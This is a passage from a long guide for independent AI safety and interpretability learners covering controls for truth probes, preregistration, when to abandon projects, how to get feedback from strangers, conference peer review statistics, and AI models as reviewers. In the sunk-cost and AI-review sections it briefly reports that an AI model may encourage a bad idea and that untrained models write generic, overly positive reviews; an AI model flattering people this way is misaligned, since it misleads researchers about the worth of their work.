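For a random control, she can train the same probe on activations from a copy of the model with random parameters. If that probe gets about 50 percent, her result depends on something the model learned. If it gets 88 percent, most of her score comes from the statements themselves. The control should differ from the real experiment only in the factor she is testing, so Heap and colleagues kept the random parameters similar in size to the trained ones.

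A random control doesn't rule out every other explanation. For example, the model might have learned only which words often appear together, and nothing about truth. She can list these rival explanations and, for each one, find a test where it predicts a different result than her own claim does.

| Rival explanation for the 94 percent | Test | Result if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorized reworded facts | Put all statements about a city in the same set | The score drops sharply |
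| Most statements are true | Score true and false statements separately | The probe does badly on false ones |
| The probe detects familiar word pairs | Add "not" to the statements | The probe calls "Paris is not in France" true |
| The wording gives away the answer | Train on the words alone | The simple baseline also scores about 94 |
| She picked a lucky layer | Score that layer once on the final test set | The score falls toward that of other layers |

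Finally, she can write half a page arguing that her result is false, as if a rival had published it. She should name the weakest step and the easiest experiment that could overturn the claim, then run that experiment before showing anyone the result. This is a poor substitute for a skeptical expert, because she will still miss explanations she has never heard of. But an expert who gives her 20 minutes won't have to spend them on the obvious objections.

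### Writing the prediction down first

Preregistration means recording a prediction and the planned analysis before seeing the results. The engineer could do this in one paragraph in a dated file. She might predict that a probe on layer 14, averaged over ten seeds, will score above 80 percent on statements about new cities, and add that a score below 65 would count against her claim. This guards against hindsight. It also keeps her from quietly switching to another layer or metric, since anyone can compare the report with the plan.

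The best-known evidence that committing to a plan before seeing the results helps comes from medicine and psychology. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large US-funded heart trials from before and after 2000, when researchers began registering their main outcome in advance. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at psychology papers that journals had accepted based on their plans, before anyone knew the results. Of these, 44 percent supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 percent of ordinary papers.

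Both comparisons fit the idea that freedom in the analysis produces false positives, but neither is an experiment. Heart treatment also changed around 2000, which may have left less room for new drugs to help. Psychologists may save their riskier ideas for papers that journals accept in advance, and journals can't reject those papers for a negative result, so part of the difference comes from publication rather than the plan. The evidence also concerns professionals whose plans other people could check, whereas a solo learner can ignore her own plan without anyone noticing.

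A researcher can explore without preregistering, then preregister a test of what she finds. In interpretability, she often spends much of a project finding out what there is to explain, and a plan written on the first day would test the wrong thing. Once she has a specific claim, she can write down a prediction about data she hasn't yet used. The engineer might try 40 ideas on her first set of cities, notice that the probe fails on negated statements, and then predict how often it will fail on the cities she set aside. If she has no unused data, she can generate new statements or try another model. If she can't do that either, she can still report the pattern as something she noticed while exploring, along with the number of other things she tried.

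## When should a solo researcher drop a project?

When an experiment gives disappointing results, a solo researcher can fix it, try another approach to the same question, or drop the question. A supervisor would ask at their next meeting which she had chosen. Working alone, she can spend months on a project without ever deciding to continue it.

### How a project drifts

Some projects drift before the first experiment. In 2025 Nanda warned beginners, especially those with academic habits, against reading papers for months before writing any code. A recent graduate who was starting alone recognized the habit in a comment on Nanda's guide. The graduate would read an article that recommended one direction, then follow a link to another that recommended something else, and got less done and learned less than they would have by trying something.

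A software developer who decided in 2022 to become an AI safety research engineer allowed about six months for the change. The developer later regretted spending so much time on course readings and notes, and recommended splitting time 60/40 between theory and practice instead of 90/10. Another newcomer read forum posts about tackling the hard part of alignment first, and took them to mean working out from scratch how to align an AI far more capable than people. As a result, the newcomer did either no research or work only loosely related to the problem.

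Other projects address a question that the field has already answered or stopped pursuing. In September 2025, Nanda judged that making small refinements to sparse autoencoders was a fad near its end. The developer worried that a team at Google or OpenAI might run a similar experiment and make an independent project obsolete within weeks. A learner can search the literature with an AI model in about an hour, and should repeat the search during the project.

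Building tools is probably the most comfortable way for a software engineer to drift. She gets feedback on her code in seconds but almost none on her research question, so she may spend a month on an elegant program for storing activations. One independent researcher, who had quit a job to retrain, advised others to have good tools but not to let building them take over. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, explains in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018) that this balance is hard to get right because a tool saves more time the earlier she builds it, but she will know better what it should do once she has run some experiments.

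She may also invent words, with no colleague to ask what they mean. Suppose she calls a layer "sticky" when her probe still works there after she rewords the statements. By the third month she also uses the word for layers where two probes have similar weights, which is a different property, and in her notes she treats evidence for one as evidence for the other. She also won't find earlier work by searching for a word that only she uses.

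Stopping a project after three months feels like wasting that time. One developer spent 453 hours on a team project that began at AI Safety Camp in 2023 and lasted 10 to 12 months. The team got a paper into a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The developer still thought they should have published what they had when the camp ended, because the extra months had not improved the results.

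### Two weeks or eight months

Nanda recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks. Each ends with a post-mortem, similar to the review Nanda recommends after a throwaway project. The learner then drops the project unless it seems truly promising.

This makes sense because a beginner knows so little about the quality of her ideas. Suppose one in five is good, and she can recognize a good one after two weeks. If she commits to one idea for twelve weeks, she has a 20 percent chance of having picked a good one. If she tries six ideas for two weeks each, the chance that at least one is good is

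1 − 0.8⁶ = 0.74

She also gets to practice starting and reviewing a project six times instead of once.

The independent researcher who had a security paper accepted at a workshop in 2026 disagreed with Nanda, because switching projects whenever the work got difficult had kept them from contributing anything substantial. The accepted paper took about eight months, with two weeks to establish that the idea was feasible, four months to build and evaluate it, and another four months to write it up. The researcher believes that failure teaches people why a problem is hard, and that someone who keeps trying new ideas on one narrow problem eventually learns enough to make progress.

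Experienced researchers also get stuck for long periods. A lecture from Stanford's human-computer interaction group calls these periods swamps and warns that nearly every project has one. Two weeks without progress is therefore weak evidence against a project.

People also give up on many good ideas. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018), in *Learning When to Quit*, studied proposals for internet standards, which teams can revise, publish or abandon. They estimated that 60 percent of the proposals were good enough to publish, but only a third of those survived review. If no bad proposals got through, half of the 80 percent that teams abandoned were good. These teams had already written a full proposal, so a beginner's abandoned ideas are probably worse on average.

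Such mistakes weaken the case for sprints. If the learner also keeps only a third of her good ideas, her chance of finding and keeping at least one in six sprints falls to

1 − (1 − 0.2/3)⁶ = 0.34

This is still better than 20 percent, but she may find the good idea in week ten and have little time left to finish it.

Personal experience can't settle the dispute. The developer and the security researcher each stayed with one project for most of a year and got a workshop paper, but the developer regrets it and the security researcher recommends it. Neither knows what would have happened if they had dropped the project earlier. The security researcher's method is also closer to Nanda's than it sounds, because it began with a two-week test and Nanda tells learners to continue a project that is going well. Nanda and the security researcher mainly disagree about what to do when the work gets hard.

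Steinhardt suggests asking why an attempt failed. A person who says "I tried X and it didn't work" has usually tried a tiny fraction of the ways to do X. Steinhardt once spent months trying different approaches before realizing that they all failed for the same reason, although he had the data to see this after a couple of weeks. He treats discouragement as a good reason to try to prove that an idea can't work, not as evidence that it's wrong. If he can't prove it, he often becomes more optimistic.

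A learner can also drop an approach but keep working on the same question. *Lean Research* points out that many great projects were a series of small steps toward a larger aim, so a learner can work in short steps and still have an ambitious goal.

How long to persist also depends on what else she could work on. In *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018) modeled a researcher who can either continue an uncertain project or search for another. They explain in *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project* (INSEAD Knowledge) that if the chance of success is below about 50 percent, it hardly affects the best time to stop, which depends mostly on how fast the researcher finds new projects and how fast she usually completes successful ones.

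A simplified calculation shows why her usual speed matters. Suppose a project has a 30 percent chance of being good, and a good project is equally likely to succeed in any week, taking *m* weeks on average. After *t* weeks without success, the chance that it is good is

0.3e^(−t/m) / (0.3e^(−t/m) + 0.7)

After eight weeks, this comes to 5 percent if good projects take four weeks on average, but 21 percent if they take sixteen.

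Sprints therefore suit an interpretability beginner who has quick experiments and a list of untried ideas. Someone doing theory may have only one promising idea in six months and should usually stay with it longer. Persistence also makes more sense once the uncertain part has worked and the rest is just laborious. A learner who has abandoned her last four projects at the first difficulty should probably take the next one as far as a write-up, because she has had no practice with the later stages of a project.

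### Doing the risky step first

Steinhardt used to start with the easy parts of a project. He would often reach the hard part, find it couldn't be done, and have to throw away the finished work. He now tries to start with the steps most likely to fail per unit of time.

Suppose the engineer wants to show that her truth probe also works on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France". Step A is to build a large, clean set of statements, which takes four weeks and has a 90 percent chance of success. Step B is to show that the probe gets at least 70 percent right on a small handwritten set. It takes one week and has a 30 percent chance of success. She needs both steps, and she finds out whether each has worked only when she finishes it. The average time she spends is

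starting with A: 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 weeks

starting with B: 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 weeks

Whichever step she does first, she has a 27 percent chance of completing both, and a successful project takes five weeks. The better order saves her time only when the project fails, which is the more likely outcome.

For a project with more steps, she can calculate

(1 − p) / T

for each one, where *p* is its chance of success and *T* is the time it takes, and do the steps in order from the highest value to the lowest. Here step A gets 0.1 / 4 = 0.025 and step B gets 0.7 / 1 = 0.7.

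It can be better to start with a quick step than with the step most likely to fail. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a hard task takes four hours and succeeds 40 percent of the time. Doing the easy task first saves an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, because the researcher can skip the hard task if the easy one fails. Doing the hard task first saves an average of only 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes.

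That calculation assumes that failures appear only at the end of a task. If they can appear at any moment, Steinhardt compares the rates

ln(1/p) / T

which are 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task narrowly goes first. Since the probabilities are guesses anyway, such close calls aren't worth much thought. For the engineer's project, both methods put step B far ahead.

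A solo researcher can often find out whether a step will work without completing it. Steinhardt suggests downloading a few thousand examples and reading some of them before preparing a whole dataset. A researcher can also replace a difficult component with a version that has an unfair advantage, such as access to the test answers. If the system still does badly, building the real component won't fix it.

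Steinhardt had made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach. Afterwards, he finished a project every four months on average, though he acknowledges that other changes contributed.

### Why people keep going

Escalation of commitment means persisting with a course of action despite bad news about it. One possible cause is the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because of what they have already spent. Bogdanov et al. (2026) found that the effect applies to effort. When continuing required more work, people were more likely to continue if they had already worked hard.

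The sunk cost effect may work differently for money. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the effect when people imagined an investment, but when decisions had real financial consequences, people who had invested more were less likely to continue. A solo learner mostly invests effort, so the results of Bogdanov et al. are closer to her situation, though a laboratory task is very different from a three-month project.

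Optimism can also lead people to continue a failing project. Sleesman and three colleagues reviewed research on escalation, the tendency to persist with a failing course of action, among entrepreneurs, government agencies and climbers on Mount Everest. They found that positivity contributed to it in all these settings. Polite readers, or an AI model that encourages a bad idea, may make a learner too optimistic.

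In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five remedies for senior executives' tendency to stick with failing new products. Better information did not help much, and neither did having the executives set their own stopping rule at launch. Committing them to a rule set by someone else worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still. No remedy removed the tendency completely. This is discouraging for a solo learner, who usually has to write her own rule and apply it to herself.

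A stopping rule can backfire. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, asked 128 business students whether to continue a product whose market share had fallen to 23.75 percent. Students who knew of a rule requiring at least 25 percent saw the result as less bad than the others did and were more likely to continue, apparently because they treated 25 percent as a target within reach. The rule had this effect even on students who were new to the project. They were more willing to stop than the original managers, but only when there was no rule. Liang tested only a near miss, so the rule might have a different effect when the result is far below the threshold.

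Frequent reviews may not help either. In *A Behavioral Study on Abandonment Decisions in Multistage Projects* (Long, Nasiry and Wu, 2020), people managing a simulated project tended to abandon it too late, though some stopped too early, and they were more likely to stop after its value dropped. Those with only a few chances to review the project were less likely to continue when they should have abandoned it. Long (2018), in *For Project Managers, Fewer Reviews Might Yield Timelier Decisions*, therefore suggests that managers limit their reviews.

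This is some reason to doubt very short sprints. However, Long and colleagues attribute part of the delay to a preference for leaving things as they are. Under Nanda's default, a learner who does nothing stops, so that preference might favor dropping the project. The results also suggest deciding once, at the end of a sprint, instead of reconsidering every evening or quitting right after a bad result.

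How the learner thinks about the project at the start may also matter. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) reports experiments in which some people first saw a project described as a real option, meaning an initial investment that buys the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. They took later bad news more seriously and escalated their commitment less than people who had not been involved from the start. The engineer could treat step B the same way, as one week's work that gives her the option to spend four more.

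### A written stopping rule

Before starting on negated statements, the engineer could write down the following rule.

- Question: does a truth probe trained on plain statements also work on negated ones?
- By Monday, January 11, test the probe on 200 handwritten negated statements about new cities, half of them true.
- Stop if it gets less than 70 percent right. A score of 69 counts as a failure.
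- Allow one extension of two days, and only to fix a specific error, such as a mislabeled file.
- After a failure, spend half a day writing down what happened and why, then start the next idea on the list.
- After a success, ask a friend whether to continue. If the friend agrees, spend four weeks building the full set of statements and decide again on February 8.

Only two statements separate 69 percent from 70, so the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. But any other threshold would also be arbitrary, and she would be just as tempted to excuse a near miss.

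The friend should be someone who understands the experiment but has not worked on it. On January 11 the engineer sends the friend her results, whatever they are, and a list of her other ideas. She leaves out the 70 percent threshold, because Liang's outsiders also became more willing to continue when they knew of a threshold. The friend then asks, "If you had never worked on this, would you start it today instead of one of the others?" If her answer relies on the time she has already spent, or doesn't convince the friend, she drops the project.

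## Who will review the work of someone without an institution?

The engineer's friend can help her decide whether to drop a project, but may not know enough to notice a missing control or recognize an old idea. She has to ask strangers to check for these problems. Several channels are open to people without the backing of a university or employer, and few cost money. Depending on the channel, a reader may be able to judge her code, whether her claim is true, whether it matters, or how much progress she is making.

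The figures in the table for forum editors, emails and NeurIPS come from published accounts. The other waits and risks are rough guesses. Channels change their terms, so she should check a channel's page before relying on that channel.

| Channel | Access and cost | Usual wait | Risk of no reply | Who reads the work | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post | Anyone, once a moderator approves a first contribution; free | Hours to days | High for an unknown author | Anyone from beginners to leading researchers | Importance |
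| Alignment Forum post | Members, or LessWrong users whose post a member or moderator promotes; free | Hours to days | Moderate | Mostly alignment researchers | Truth, importance |
| Forum editor | Users with 100 karma on LessWrong or 200 on the EA Forum; free | About a day | Low | A professional editor | Whether the text supports the claim |
| Research chat server | Anyone with an invitation; free | Minutes to days | Moderate | Learners and some researchers | Code |
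| Email to a paper's author | Anyone; free | Days | About 90 percent for a beginner | An expert on that exact topic | Truth of one step |
| Workshop review | Anyone; usually free to submit | Weeks to months | Low | Researchers in the subfield | Truth, importance |
| Conference review | Anyone; usually free to submit | Ten weeks for reviews and four months for a decision (NeurIPS 2021) | Very low | Usually three or four researchers | Truth, importance |
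| Hackathon | Entrants; often free | Days to weeks | Low, though some entrants may get only a score | Judges | Importance |
| Career adviser | People who apply; often free | Weeks | Moderate | Someone who knows the job market better than the experiment | Progress |
| Local group | People nearby; often free | Until the next meeting | Low | Whoever attends | Code, progress |
| Paid review | Anyone who can pay | As agreed | Very low | Whoever she hires | Code |

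The forum editor is the easiest of these to overlook. Justis, a professional editor, explained in *PSA* (2025) that LessWrong pays for him to comment on drafts, on anything from typos to whether the argument makes sense. He can follow most technical posts, so he might notice that the engineer's conclusion goes further than her results, but he won't find a leak in her data. LessWrong users need 100 karma (points from other users' votes) to use the service. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires 200, according to Justis's *PSA* on that site. Newcomers therefore can't use the editor for their first post, when they probably need him most. Anyone may write to the EA Forum's own team, for example to ask whether readers there would like a post, but the team may take longer and give less detail.

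Chat servers are better for small technical questions. In September 2025 Nanda listed a Slack workspace and two Discord servers where people discuss interpretability. Slack invitation links can expire after a month, so a group may still be active even if its link doesn't work.

Few of these channels will show her whether she is improving, because most readers see only one piece of her work. She could ask the same person to read two short write-ups, six months apart, and say which mistakes have disappeared. A local group or a paid reviewer is more likely to agree to this than someone who wrote a famous paper.

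### Writing to a stranger

People who send cold emails, meaning emails to someone they have never met, should expect most of them to go unanswered. Vinitsky, a researcher who traces almost every good opportunity in his career to a cold email, used to get replies to about 10 percent of them and now gets about 25 percent. These are one person's estimates, and he acknowledges that people with names like his get better responses than others do. If each email independently has a 10 percent chance of a reply, the chance of at least one reply is

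7 emails: 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52

22 emails: 1 − 0.9²² = 0.90

At 25 percent, eight emails would give a 90 percent chance. The engineer may not know of 22 people who could judge her result, so she has good reason to improve the email.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, Nanda said there is a decent chance he will answer an email if he can do so within a minute, but anything longer has to meet a high bar. He advises people to put the most important information first, on the assumption that the reader is busy and may stop at any point. Details can go in a linked document that the email summarizes in one paragraph.

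Nanda encourages anyone thinking of emailing him to email someone else instead. Prominent researchers get the most messages and have the least time, while someone who joined a team six months ago can often answer the same question and may even have time to mentor. He suggests writing to the first author listed on a paper, who is usually more junior than the last. When people ask him for mentoring, he tells them to apply to MATS.

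Schaeffer (2023), in *Advice on Sending Cold Emails*, recommends three sentences: who the sender is, why they are writing to this person, and a concrete request. Nanda and Jemima (2025), in *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG*, a guide for an effective altruism conference, allow more room. They suggest adding one to three pieces of evidence that the sender will do valuable work, since a busy person wants to estimate how much good a reply would do. That makes sense for someone who wants career advice. The engineer wants a technical answer, and her experiment is the best evidence she can offer, so three sentences are probably enough. She might write:

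> I'm a software engineer, and I rebuilt the truth probes from your paper on a newer model. They score 94 percent on plain statements about new cities but 61 percent on negated ones. You are one of the few people who have tested both. Did you see a similar drop, or might I have written the negations wrong (step 3 of the linked page)?

A researcher could answer a specific question about their own paper from memory, but "Could you give me feedback on my project?" would require them to open the project, work out what it claims and choose what to comment on. Vinitsky thinks generic requests have almost no chance of a reply. A good request makes the reader feel like one of a small group who could help. He thinks emails need to be more specific when the sender is less established.

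The linked page should fit on one side of paper. It needs the claim in one sentence, what she did, the main result with its baseline, a few random examples, and the explanations she has already ruled out. It should also mark the step she trusts least. Many people hide that step to look competent, but marking it gives the reader something definite to confirm or correct.

She should send this page right after the short test on handwritten negated statements, when an answer can still save her the month it would take to build the full set.

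Some people ask for feedback without showing any work. One learner posted a plan to enter the field and asked for advice. The career adviser who replied had seen no work in a form that anyone could comment on, and wondered whether the learner was trying too hard to finish things before showing them. The learner had a paper and an explanatory video online but hadn't mentioned them in the post. The learner had also exchanged emails with the researchers whose papers it built on, but probably hadn't made clear that criticism was welcome.

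If someone agrees to a call, *Things that make me enjoy giving career advice* recommends rephrasing the advice aloud so the adviser can correct any misunderstanding. It also warns against nodding along to please the adviser. The engineer could end the call by saying which experiment she now plans to run and asking whether that follows from the advice.

### Is peer review free mentorship?

Peer review largely avoids the problem of unanswered emails, because conference and workshop organizers assign researchers to read each submission and recommend whether to accept it. Workshops are smaller meetings, often attached to a conference, and accept papers more readily. The independent researcher whose security paper a workshop accepted in 2026 describes peer review as more or less free mentorship. In this researcher's view, anyone can praise a blog post, but reviewers give detailed technical criticism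 that is hard to get elsewhere, and even a rejected author learns what researchers in the field value.

NeurIPS hid authors' names from reviewers in 2021, so a missing affiliation could not count against a paper directly. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that 99.7 percent of submissions had at least three reviews when the reviews were released, a far higher response rate than cold emails get.

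The decision to accept or reject is much less dependable. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who ran the conference that year, randomly chose 10 percent of the submissions and sent a copy of each to a separate committee. The committees didn't know about the experiment. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, one committee accepted 206 and the other accepted 195, and they disagreed on 203.

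papers on which the committees disagreed: 203 / 882 = 23.0 percent

accepted papers that the other committee rejected: 203 / (206 + 195) = 50.6 percent

rejected papers that the other committee accepted: 203 / (1,764 − 401) = 14.9 percent

Two committees choosing at random, with the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on 35.1 percent of papers. The actual committees disagreed less often, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. If scores follow bell curves, then when one committee preferred one of two papers, the other agreed about 70 percent of the time.

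The 2014 NeurIPS experiment gave similar results. Two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 percent, and a rejected paper had a 17.5 percent chance of acceptance by the other committee. Its organizers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, later ran simulations and concluded in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the inconsistency comes from reviewers' subjective judgments. They also traced 680 papers the conference had rejected and found that many were not dead ends.

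For one author, the 2021 figures mean that a rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance of how a second committee would decide. A second committee would have accepted a randomly chosen paper about 23 percent of the time. That chance fell to 15 percent if the first committee had rejected the paper and rose to 49 percent if it had accepted it. The 15 percent includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, it would be 18 percent (203 / 1,127).

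These are averages over hopeless papers and borderline ones, so they aren't any particular author's odds. They also don't mean that she should resubmit the same paper until somebody accepts it. If each new committee had a 15 percent chance of accepting, three more attempts would succeed with probability

1 − 0.85³ = 0.39

but each further rejection makes it more likely that the paper is weak, so the true figure for an unchanged paper is lower. Revising it between attempts could raise the figure.

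Authors also tend to overestimate their chance of acceptance. In a survey at the same conference, their median estimate was about 70 percent, while the actual rate was about 26 percent. Authors with one accepted and one rejected paper thought the rejected one was better about a third of the time. Co-authors who shared several papers disagreed with each other just as often about which were better, so an author's disagreement with a committee doesn't show which of them is wrong.

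Neither experiment measured whether the reviewers' comments were right or useful. A reviewer might recommend rejection partly out of taste and still point out that the engineer never compared her probe with one trained on the words alone. She can run that comparison to see whether the objection holds. A remark such as "limited novelty" is harder to test unless the reviewer names an earlier paper. The comments can therefore be more useful to her than the decision if she turns them into things to check.

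Reviewers still don't do most of what a mentor does. Authors who submitted to NeurIPS in late May 2021 saw their first reviews in early August, then had a week to respond, with some further discussion afterwards. By then it was too late for a reviewer to warn them that the experiment wasn't worth running. The review was free, but an independent researcher had to spend months writing the paper to get it.

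Nanda is more comfortable than the independent researcher is with beginners starting with a blog post, and he thinks interpretability researchers care less about peer review than people in most academic fields do. The engineer could post a short account first, correct any mistakes readers find, and then submit a short paper to a workshop. Many workshops let authors submit the same work to a conference later.

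### Review under heavier load

Submissions to ICLR, another large machine learning conference, rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. This growth could easily have made decisions more random, since the conference needed many more reviewers. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) looked for such an increase in randomness across 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews. Huang is an independent researcher too, and used only public data.

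Repeating the NeurIPS experiment every year would be expensive, so Huang built a statistical model of the reviews. It separates differences between papers, which a paper's reviewers tend to agree on, from differences between its reviewers:

share of score variation due to the paper = σ² / (σ² + 1)

Here σ² is the variance in quality between papers, and 1 is the variance between reviewers of the same paper. The share ranged from 0.38 to 0.58 across the years. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper and estimated that they would disagree on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years.

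The true figure may be somewhat higher. When Huang compared the method with the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9 percent disagreement with four reviewers per paper, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6 percent. One likely reason is that reviewers see each other's opinions before settling on final scores, so they agree more than they would independently. An author who gets the same complaint from three reviewers may therefore have fewer than three independent opinions.

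By 2025, authors were withdrawing 25.3 percent of ICLR papers before a decision. In Huang's simulations with two reviewers per paper, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year without the withdrawn papers. With them, it rose by only 0.21, which is too little to distinguish from no change. So the evidence through 2025 doesn't show that review has become more random, though it was already considerably random when the conference was small.

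The reviews that authors receive may have changed more than the decisions. Huang cites research estimating that language models had written or substantially altered 10.6 percent of the text in ICLR's 2024 reviews. Someone who submits a paper to get feedback from human experts may get some of it from a language model she could have used herself.

### How forums screen newcomers

Forums have had to deal with large numbers of AI-written posts. LessWrong's moderators review a new user's first contribution before it appears, and one of them has compared a first post to a job application. In 2026 they began enforcing the rules on AI text more strictly. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires users to put text that a language model wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block. An automatic detector scores the rest, and the site rejects posts that score above a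 threshold, including those by established users. The moderators also announced that they would lower the threshold.

Authors may still use a model for research or light editing if the words are their own. But *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from including any AI-written text. A newcomer who writes her own draft and asks a model to smooth every paragraph could have her first post rejected, even if all the ideas and experiments are hers. People who don't write English confidently are particularly at risk.

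The discussion under the 2026 announcement shows how much an author's reputation helps. Nanda worried that the rules would cover several of his popular posts, which he had dictated and then edited with a model's help. The moderators checked, found that the detector hadn't flagged the posts, and told him they were fine. They also invited any author who stood behind every claim in a heavily AI-edited post to ask them before publishing it. Newcomers can ask too, but they probably don't know about the invitation.

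The EA Forum labels posts that seem AI-written instead of rejecting them. Since July 2026, it has run posts through a detector and marked those that score high enough as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see the label on a saved draft before they publish, and can dispute it with the moderators.

Any such screen will reject some newcomers who wrote their own posts. Suppose that 80 of 100 first posts are AI-written and 20 are not, and that the screen rejects 95 percent of the AI-written posts and 5 percent of the others (these numbers are invented). It rejects 76 AI-written posts and one human post, so about 99 percent of its rejections are correct. But a person who wrote every word of her post still has a 5 percent chance of rejection, and no obvious way to prove that she wrote it.

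Moderators judge quality as well as authorship, and their standard can change. A LessWrong moderator wrote in *LW moderation* (2023) that the sensible standard depends on how many new people are arriving. A modest but sound replication might therefore be rejected in a month with many newcomers, even if it would have been accepted in a quieter one.

Readers also screen posts themselves. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed*, a daily reader of the EA Forum reports seeing 15 to 20 posts a day. The reader wants to give new users a chance, but has found that a long, complicated post by a new user with no upvotes is usually AI-generated and a waste of time. Upvotes make other people more willing to read a post, so a newcomer whose first few visitors don't upvote may never get a careful reader.

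The engineer can make her post look less like the ones readers skip. She should put the result and its main weakness in the first two sentences, keep the post short, link to the code, and include details that only someone who ran the experiment would know, such as which 12 test statements the probe got wrong. Before writing it, she can ask in one of LessWrong's open threads whether the idea would interest people, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* suggests. LessWrong also shows rejected posts and sends their authors standard reasons, which can tell her which rule or expectation she missed but are not a review of her experiment.

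### What silence means

An unanswered email is very weak evidence about the work in it. Suppose an expert answers 15 percent of emails about good ideas and 5 percent of emails about bad ones, and that half of the engineer's ideas are good. After one email with no reply, the chance that her idea is good is

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.95) = 0.47

It was 0.50 before she wrote. If ten experts independently fail to answer, the chance falls to

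0.85¹⁰ / (0.85¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁰) = 0.25

But ten copies of the same email aren't independent tests of the idea, because a vague subject line or a large request could have put off all ten readers. If three or four emails go unanswered, she should change the email before she changes the project. She could ask for something smaller, or write to people who have published less. In Vinitsky's experience, people either reply or forget the email completely, so she loses little by trying.

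A forum post or comment may get no response because other users can't see it. When LessWrong tightened its moderation in 2023, *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* announced that new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. A researcher who gets no response can check whether her post or comment is visible while she is logged out. If it is, most likely few people read past the title.

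A downvote shows that somebody saw the post and wanted others to see less of it, but not why. The voter may have found an error, disliked the style, suspected AI writing or known an older paper with the same result. One or two downvotes on a post with few readers could easily reflect one person's taste. If a post gets many, she should ask a specific person what went wrong, since she can't tell from the total which of these problems to fix. Upvotes are just as hard to interpret. If a post has 40 upvotes and no comments, some readers liked it, but she has no reason to think that any of them opened the code.

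If she has no answer after two weeks, she can send one short follow-up and rephrase her question as a choice: "Is the drop more likely to come from the model or from my negated statements?" While she waits, she can write 20 new negated statements by a different method and see whether the score stays at 61 percent.

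## Can an AI model stand in for a reviewer?

AI models reply to everyone, usually within minutes. The engineer can show one her page about truth probes tonight instead of waiting for a stranger to reply, and she will probably get a longer answer. The evidence supports taking the model's comments on her methods seriously, but gives her little reason to trust its praise or its opinion of whether the project matters.

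### An AI review for every paper

AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave every paper in its full review phase one AI review and at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under a dollar each. The conference labelled the AI reviews as such, and they contained no score or recommendation.

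Authors and committee members could then rate reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about them, on a scale from −2 to 2. The conference received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table gives their five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
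| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |
| Not making technical errors | −0.22 |
| Not giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |

In written comments, people complained most often that the AI reviews misjudged a paper's novelty and importance. They also found the reviews long and picky, and pointed out that they misread equations and tables. Among committee members who responded, 47 percent said the AI review had raised a concern that a human would have struggled to find, and 49 percent said it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

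These ratings are opinions from volunteers who knew which reviews came from an AI model. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because an AI review could not recommend rejecting their paper. An author may also give a review credit for reporting an error that does not exist.

Biswas and colleagues therefore ran a test with known answers. They had a language model plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference, then counted how many the reviewing system reported. For comparison, they gave the same papers to a model with one ordinary request for a review. The reviewing system looked for one type of flaw at a time. It could run Python code when checking experiments and correctness, and search the web when judging significance. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it.

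| Type of planted flaw | Found with one request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem and how the paper frames it) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Most of the improvement came from looking for one type of flaw at a time. The stage devoted to each flaw's type found 61 percent of the flaws before the final review was written. For significance, that stage found 53 percent, but the final review mentioned only 45 percent, so combining the answers into one document lost some good criticism. A learner who copies this method should read the separate answers, not just a summary.

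Even the full system would often leave something out. If a draft has three such flaws and the system finds each one independently, the chance that it finds them all is

0.64³ = 0.26

The test did not count false alarms, and flaws that a language model plants in a good paper may be easier or harder to find than a beginner's own mistakes. Still, the weak result for a single request fits earlier research. In their survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that models without special training or a staged procedure tend to write generic, overly positive reviews.

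### More revisions, but not necessarily better papers

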